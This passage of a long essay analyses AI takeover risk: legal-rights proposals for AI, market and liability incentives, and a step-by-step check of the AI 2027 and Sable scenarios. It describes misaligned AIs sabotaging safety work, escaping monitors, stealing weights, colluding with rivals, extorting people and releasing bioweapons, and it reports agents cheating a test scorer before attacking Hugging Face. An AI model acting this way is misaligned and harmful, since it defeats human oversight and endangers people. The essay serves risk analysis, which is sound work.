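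Trust matters even when the gains from trade are large, because attacking is still the best response to a side that is about to attack. If long-run trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading if it thinks the other is at least 17% likely to trade. If trade is worth 5,500, that probability must be at least 67%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both sides might still attack, and see legal rights partly as a signal that humans intend to cooperate.

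The model's most questionable assumption is that conquest yields 5,000 once, while the value of trade grows forever. An AI that had seized the world's chips and power stations could keep using them and build more. If the conqueror's economy also grows, the comparison depends on whether humans contribute more than the resources they use. The hot dog example shows how small that contribution can be.

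Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading, and an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. All of this evidence concerns groups of roughly similar ability, all of which needed human labour.

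Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights make no difference to a system too weak to threaten anyone or to one so strong that it risks nothing by attacking. Rights help with systems in between, but could backfire if such a system used its earnings to become unstoppable. The proposal is therefore meant to make an intermediate period safer, and its value depends on how long that period lasts. A software intelligence explosion might leave only months to pass the laws and build trust.

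### Barnett's case for integration

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects misaligned systems to appear well before any AI can take over the world, and to try to escape or argue for their freedom. If humans always refuse, he argues, AI systems will have to keep getting better at deception while humans keep getting better at surveillance. With legal rights, an AI that wanted only paperclips could openly earn money and buy them, and would avoid crimes that might get it shut down. Barnett would combine rights with some controls. He thinks the rights would cost little if AI turns out to be well aligned, because aligned systems could give their income to people.

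A long reply in the comments argues that property rights would change what an AI may legally do without removing its reason to break the law. An AI that can own property can obtain more paperclips than one that can't, but it might obtain still more by also secretly releasing a pandemic. If the pandemic would double its wealth and it had a 40% chance of being caught, it might take the risk. Barnett answers that this would be a poor strategy while humans still control the physical world, and that by the time they don't, they will be too unimportant to be worth attacking. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely obstruct anyone's plans. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, since people have often displaced hunter-gatherers simply to use their land.

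The commenter also objects to Barnett's use of Fearon, because a deal that both sides prefer to war can still be extortion. The AI could demand a fortune for not releasing the pandemic, then demand more. As humans lost the power to resist, the AI could end up offering them only a painless death. Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. That answer holds only if the AI stops raising its demands, and the bargaining model gives it no reason to stop once it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

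They disagree most about why human law works. Barnett thinks people obey mainly because cheating rarely pays, and that AI systems in the same position would learn to obey too. The commenter thinks most people never seriously consider theft or murder, which is why a society can find honest judges and police officers to deal with the few who do. If almost every participant in an economy would cheat whenever it was safe, the commenter argues, the enforcers would cheat too. The attack on Hugging Face supports this worry, because many of the AI agents that joined it had started by looking for a way to cheat the test's scorer.

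Developers would also have to accept the loss. A company that spends billions on a model expects to own what it produces. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) includes a question about whether firms could profit from building AI systems with rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that the economy would grow faster if AI workers had property and contract rights, but that growth would do little to compensate the company that paid for the training.

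### Whether the market rewards caution

The argument from market discipline depends on buyers and investors noticing danger and acting on it. They do punish failures that affect them, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's files. But a system that hid its goals and did excellent work would look like a good product until it acted on those goals.

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the market tolerates caution when it costs the developer little money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. The company's revenue still grew quickly, and its stock market launch in November set a record. But a developer can still use a model it withholds from customers for research, which is where a takeover scenario usually starts.

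Recklessness doesn't seem to have cost much either. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack. Growth stalled in the autumn, but that could have many causes.

If only one developer waited 60 days before using each new model in its research, it could lose its whole lead over its Chinese competitors. Companies have planned for this kind of pressure. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

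Investors have a further reason to ignore the worst outcome. Lenders charge more interest to cover the risk that a borrower fails, as they do on Anthropic's unguaranteed building loans, but an AI takeover would ruin them whether or not they held the responsible company's debt.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law is supposed to correct this by making companies pay for harm to others. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, at least two months of its revenue at the time, to authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was bringing in that much revenue in about eight days.

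A company's liability for a catastrophe is limited by what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion, because it can lose at most $500 billion. If the disaster is a takeover, no court would collect even the $500 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, together with punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Developers would then pay for part of the catastrophic risk while courts still exist. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and a system that behaves well until it can take over would not cause any.

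Legislators have not gone nearly that far. California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. However, a revised EU law on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes software producers strictly liable for injuries and damaged property. This should strengthen their incentive to prevent ordinary accidents.

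Insurers could in principle inspect developers and charge the careless ones more, which regulators don't do, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI-related claims, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Such an exclusion may discourage a hospital or bank from deploying an AI agent, but it doesn't make a developer pay for the risks it takes with an unreleased model inside its own data centres.

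## Two published takeover scenarios checked step by step

Two detailed takeover scenarios appeared in 2025. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April, gives numerical forecasts of chips, research speed and rivals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, includes three chapters about a fictional system called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote it, put much less emphasis on dates and quantities, and offer the story as one example of how humanity could lose to AI.

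### The story of *AI 2027*

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. In March OpenBrain automates coding, and by September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a misaligned system that is better than any human at AI research. Weaker AI systems find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It builds a successor loyal to itself, which becomes superintelligent, wins the government's trust and directs workers who build robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a sham treaty that replaces them with a shared successor. By 2030 the shared successor no longer needs people, and it kills them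 with biological weapons. In an alternative ending, the committee decides to slow down, and humans stay in control.

The scenario's assumptions compare with the evidence as follows:

| Check | Assumption | Where | Figure for comparison | Effect on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback | Automated coding to superintelligence in nine months | March to December 2027 | r between 0.4 and 3.6 | Unchanged if r is high, otherwise delays |
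| Compute for experiments | Algorithmic progress 50 times as fast | September 2027 | Ceiling of 5.7 at σ = 0.71, 32 at σ = 0.83 | Delays |
| Measured speed-up | Algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | About 1.6 to 2.4 times at Anthropic | Unchanged |
| Money, chips, electricity | 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide | End of 2027 | About 16 million at the end of 2025, growing about 2.5-fold a year | Unchanged |
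| Self-sufficiency | A million new robots a month | End of 2028 | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Delays extinction, not loss of control |
| Lead | Two months over China | September 2027 | 93 days between the best public and Chinese open-weight models | Unchanged |
| Rival AI systems | American and Chinese systems collude | 2028 and 2029 | Models from competing companies sometimes protect each other in tests | Could block, if rivals are loyal to people |
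| Trade and law | People have nothing left to bargain with | 2029 and 2030 | Fighting is worth 97 out of 100 to a system that is nearly sure to win | Unchanged |

### Forecasts and results so far

This scenario accounts for supply chains, which such scenarios have been accused of ignoring. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) analyzed wafers, packaging and memory, and expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year. Better chips would raise the growth in computing power to 2.25-fold a year. Memory did become the main bottleneck in 2026. Dean also expected wafers to limit production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, which roughly agrees with Patel's forecast of a shortage of lithography machines from 2028.

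The world had just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked other forecasts and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With later figures added, the record looks like this:

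| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | 15 to 16 million |
| Electricity for AI, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10^27 operations | Above 10^26, probably not much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
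| Lead over other American companies, end of 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading developer's annual revenue, late 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter pace |

The scenario's biggest forecasting error on hardware is the size of training runs. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, under a tenth of what the scenario gives OpenBrain's public model in late 2025. Developers came close to the forecast with much smaller runs than expected, so the error gives little reason to expect a shortage of training compute to stop them.

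At the end of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo found the speed-up of research behind the scenario's schedule, but it has since caught up. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI had made software progress about 2.4 times as fast by October, or about 1.6 times using the slower estimate for all developers. Both numbers depend on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and on the assumption that chips supplied half of earlier progress. On this measure, the scenario was about right 20 months in advance.

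### The jump expected in 2027

The forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends. For 2027, the authors needed a theory of how fast AI can improve itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long a fixed team of humans on a fixed stock of chips would need for each step, and then how much AI would speed up the work:

| Step | Median time for humans alone | AI speed-up at the start of the step |
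|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 |
| To a researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research in nine months. This is less progress than it sounds, because a fixed team slows down as ideas get harder to find. In the growth model, with β at 0.5 and efficiency at first tripling every year, 118 years of such work would make algorithms about 4,300 times as efficient. Steady tripling would get there in under eight years. If software supplies half of AI progress, that equals about four years of ordinary AI progress, slightly more than the three years that Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance of happening within one year. But their estimate applies to a company that has already automated all its research,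 while Kokotajlo and Lifland start from automated coding.

Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a wide range of dates for superintelligence. The median is April 2028, and the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The first speed-up is only fivefold because coding is just part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast, but somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, raise the pace of research 50-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could produce a 50-fold speed-up only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were above about 0.85.

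In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the limit for unlimited coding labour is around 15-fold in the group's newer model. Going further takes better research taste, which has the same effect as more experimental compute, because a system that chooses experiments five times as well learns five times as much from the same chips. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, also treats experiments as a limit but accepts that AI systems might choose better ones and waste fewer.

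In the newer model, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves research taste enough to bring the next tenfold gain sooner. The forecasters base their estimate of this effect on how much better a company's best researcher is than its typical one, and on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability in other fields. Neither directly measures research taste in AI systems. The closest available measurement is Epoch AI's invention test, in which models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. The rise from a 4-fold speed-up in March to a 50-fold one in September therefore depends on an ability that tests in 2026 did not find.

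### What the revised dates mean

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI that can do all human intellectual work to arrive, but their median dates were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch had studied the group's model and expected superhuman coders to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

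Lifland and his colleagues then found a mistake in their model, which he explains to AXRP. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model doubled the speed of progress and kept it there, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a new version published in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, in large part because AI helps less along the way. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, according to FutureSearch. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

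These delays postpone the scenario but don't refute it. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the original pace, and with slower growth in compute and staff, the events of 2027 would take place between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Every stage would still happen in the same order. The delay would help only if somebody used it, for example to negotiate a treaty or to test models for longer. As of December 2026, the scenario's date for automated coding hasn't passed yet.

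A slower takeoff changes the scenario more than one that starts later, because it shrinks the leader's advantage throughout. Lifland's median estimate of the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence is now two years, compared with nine months in the scenario, and he sees a substantial chance that it will take ten years or more.

### Rivals and robots

OpenBrain's lead is the scenario's weakest forecast for 2025. Lifland says the group could have foreseen a close race, because no company was going to own most of the chips. In such a race, several strong companies could check one another, and the public would see new AI abilities sooner. But the companies would also trust one another less and race harder. He suspects the government would pick a favourite, which could then crush the rest. In the scenario, officials plan to seize other companies' data centres if necessary, which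 would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

A two-month lead is enough if research runs at 50 times the normal speed, as in the scenario, because the lead then equals more than eight years of research at the old pace. If experiments limit the speed-up to 5.7-fold, the same lead equals less than a year, and a rival has a much better chance of stopping the front-runner.

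The AI Futures Project scenario also deals with rivals by having the Chinese system recognise what the American one is doing and agree to cooperate against humans. This requires the systems in both countries to be misaligned. One loyal system as capable as the others might expose the plan, or at least give people a reason to stop.

The scenario's physical buildout moves too fast. By the end of 2028, workers following AI instructions have built factories that make a million robots a month. If these are humanoids, production has to double about every four and a half months from its 2025 level. At the recent rate of one doubling every six months, production would reach a million a month in spring 2030. Denain and Rivière's estimates are lower still, although they assume human managers.

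The scenario compares the growth of the robot economy to a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison leaves out most of the supply chain, because a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools from others. The scenario's doubling time of about a year still agrees well with Binder's calculations, which include suppliers. But in Binder's calculations, the first doubling of energy production takes four to five years.

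AI 2027 partly makes the mistake of assuming that a fast software loop means fast industry, though less than many of its readers do. Its superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and waits more than two years before killing anyone. Lifland told AXRP that the superintelligence wants to be extremely sure it can survive without humans, and that humans have already lost by the end of 2027. If the robots took three years longer to build, people would live until about 2033 under a system they could no longer remove.

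Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned system in this position would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the argument that AI systems would respect human property because each expects a better system to overtake it eventually. Lifland answered that intelligence has limits, and a system that has reached them would have no reason to expect a better one.

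### The story of Sable

In the book's story, as retold in Astral Codex Ten's review, a company called DeepAI trains Sable, an AI that gets smarter the more chips it uses at once. DeepAI runs Sable on all the company's chips for 16 hours to work on hard mathematics. During the run, Sable begins to think in a way its monitor can't follow and plans to escape. It influences the training of a weaker consumer model so that some copies will carry out the plan. Those copies steal Sable's weights, rent computing power with stolen cryptocurrency, recruit people and sabotage other AI companies. Sable then releases a virus that resembles a light cold but causes cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous amounts of computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Once Sable has enough chips to be sure of controlling its own successor, it becomes superintelligent. It replaces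 human workers with robots or nanotechnology, and humanity dies out.

| Check | Assumption | Where | Figure for comparison | Effect on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback | Sable puts off full self-improvement | Until after the plague | r between 0.4 and 3.6 | Unchanged at first, may delay the last step |
| Compute for experiments | People supply the chips | During the plague | OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | Unchanged |
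| Measured speed-up | One run turns a safe system into a dangerous one | The 16-hour test | AI sped up Anthropic's research before it could do that research alone | Delays, by giving earlier warning |
| Money, chips, electricity | Stolen cryptocurrency pays for cloud computing | After the escape | $300 million a year rents about 17,000 chips | Blocks rapid self-improvement in secret, but not hacking or fraud |
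| Self-sufficiency | Robots or nanotechnology, whichever comes first | The end | More likely than not within ten years (Cotra), under 10% within 20 (Lee) | Delays extinction |
| Lead | Sabotage holds back other companies | After the escape | Leading American companies are a few months apart at most | Could block, if the sabotage fails |
| Rival AI systems | No loyal system stops Sable | Throughout | Rivals sometimes collude in tests, but one unwilling system blocked most alliances | Could block |
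| Trade and law | Sable needs people only for a time | Until the end | Trade protects people only while conquest is expensive | Unchanged |

### Chips, money and helpers

Sable's intelligence depends on how many chips it uses at once, so escaping should make it much less intelligent. If DeepAI had as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, an escaped copy with a budget of $300 million a year would have a hundredth of that. The copy would need more than two months for the calculations that Sable did in 16 hours, and might not be able to do them at all if they required all of DeepAI's chips at the same time.

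The story is partly consistent with this limit. Sable keeps influencing DeepAI from outside, by hacking and manipulating staff, so that the company goes on building stronger versions of Sable. It doesn't try to outgrow DeepAI from a rented data centre, and it gets the chips for its final improvement only when people hand them over.

Money is a smaller problem. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's example of Truth Terminal, a language model with a social media account that asked for funds to rent a server. Its audience donated cryptocurrency that grew to be worth more than $50 million. At $2 per chip per hour, $50 million would rent about 2,900 chips for a year, which is far too few to develop a frontier model but enough to run many copies of one.

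Sable also has human helpers, including people who believe it is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. Others might work for pay or give in to blackmail. A few of them with access to a laboratory might be enough to make the virus. In his review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus objects that each such step is an opportunity for defence. AI companies could prevent the theft of the weights by tightening their security, and laboratories could prevent the plague in the same way.

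The virus must make people desperate enough to give up their chips without killing so many that power stations and chip factories stop. Sable avoids a deadlier weapon for this reason. If Cotra's guess that AI depends on tens of millions of people is right, many others could die without stopping production, since most of the world's population doesn't work in those industries. But engineers get cancer too, and Sable has to keep supplying new cures as the virus mutates.

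Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, considers the plague unnecessary in his Astral Codex Ten review of the book. He expects investors to compete to build automated factories for the first superintelligence. Companies would then supply the chips and robots in the normal course of business, which makes the book's plot look contrived but the danger more plausible.

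### Rivals and a passive world

Alexander's main objection is to the start of the story, where Sable gets smarter by using more chips. He doubts that any method like this currently exists, and complains that the scenario gives no reason to expect one. That method lets one system go suddenly from safe to dangerous, whereas he expects many competing systems to improve gradually. Research in 2026 fits the gradual picture better. A sudden jump remains possible, but a scenario that depends on one should include an argument for it.

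Kraus finds the rest of the world too passive. DeepAI does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects AI of starting the plague. But Sable can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, when the story begins, and Kraus thinks a world with AI that capable would pay more attention. By November 2026, METR had inspected one developer's internal records, and AI agents had carried out a widely reported attack on Hugging Face. An investigator who found a strange series of break-ins in late 2026 would have good reason to suspect AI.

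People can suspect an AI and still fail to control it. The agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems within about a day, though the company soon shut them out. Sable is far more capable, but it would need to stay hidden for months or years. The attack makes it more plausible that an AI could pull off a short hack, but less plausible that it could keep a long campaign secret.

Kraus also suggests that a superintelligence might lose to the billions of highly competent AI agents that could exist by then. This is only reassuring if enough of them are independent. If a billion agents are copies of four companies' models, they amount to at most four rivals, and the copies of Sable that DeepAI sold to the public would be on Sable's side. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 also act as a single party. OpenBrain uses older models to monitor newer ones, which works until one of the monitors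 begins to help its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on rival AIs, because people wouldn't know how to keep any of them on humanity's side. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

### Which dependencies the authors left out

The table tests the charge of overlooked dependencies against both scenarios, item by item:

| Dependency | *AI 2027* | Sable | Critics who raise it |
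|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and money | Forecast year by year | Theft, then gifts from desperate people | None of these four |
| Compute for experiments | Treated as the main limit on research | Not needed until the last step | Second Thoughts, FutureSearch |
| Electricity and maintenance | Forecast to 2027; later the system waits for robots | The reason Sable keeps people alive | None of these four |
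| Robots and new technology | Superintelligence makes rapid production possible | Robots or nanotechnology, left open | Kraus, on nanotechnology |
| Rivals | One clear leader; rival systems collude | Sabotage and collusion | Kraus, Astral Codex Ten |
| Public and government reaction | A leak, a public backlash and a close vote | Almost none | Kraus, FutureSearch |

Both scenarios account for AI's need for chips, electricity and human workers. Sable spares humanity for a time because the data centres would fail without maintenance, which is the central point of the suicide argument. But *AI 2027* too easily assumes very fast robot production, and the story of Sable too easily assumes a sudden jump in ability and a world that barely reacts.

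Kraus reports the authors' argument that a superintelligence would develop nanotechnology quickly by running simulations, extracting more from existing data, designing with wide safety margins, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. He accepts that this could speed up science a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-copying factories easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. This objection does not rule out the scenario, because Sable uses robots if nanotechnology takes too long.

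### One route among many

Both works say that their case doesn't depend on the details. The AI Futures Project wrote that it was ["not particularly attached"] to its scenario and had explored many other branches. Lifland also gives a reason why a good scenario contains unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has a more than 50% chance of happening at least once in two years.

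According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would win, even though nobody can say how. They compare it to a strong chess program, which we can easily predict will beat a human without foreseeing its moves.

The chess comparison is a good answer to a critic who refutes one step and concludes that there is no danger. If DeepAI had guarded its weights better, Sable might have stayed inside the company and won its trust, as Agent-4 does. The comparison is weaker on resources, because a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent. A strong human player can beat the best program if the program starts with enough of its pieces removed. Similarly, an AI system confined to a few thousand rented chips starts with far fewer resources than one that runs a leading company's data centres.

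An objection therefore matters more if it applies to many routes. Criticism of Sable's unusual way of using chips affects only Sable's scenario. But both systems need a leading developer's computing power before they become superintelligent, and both depend on human workers for years after they first deceive their makers. A critic could weaken both scenarios by showing that developers would reliably notice the misuse of their chips, or that loyal rival systems would expose a conspiracy.
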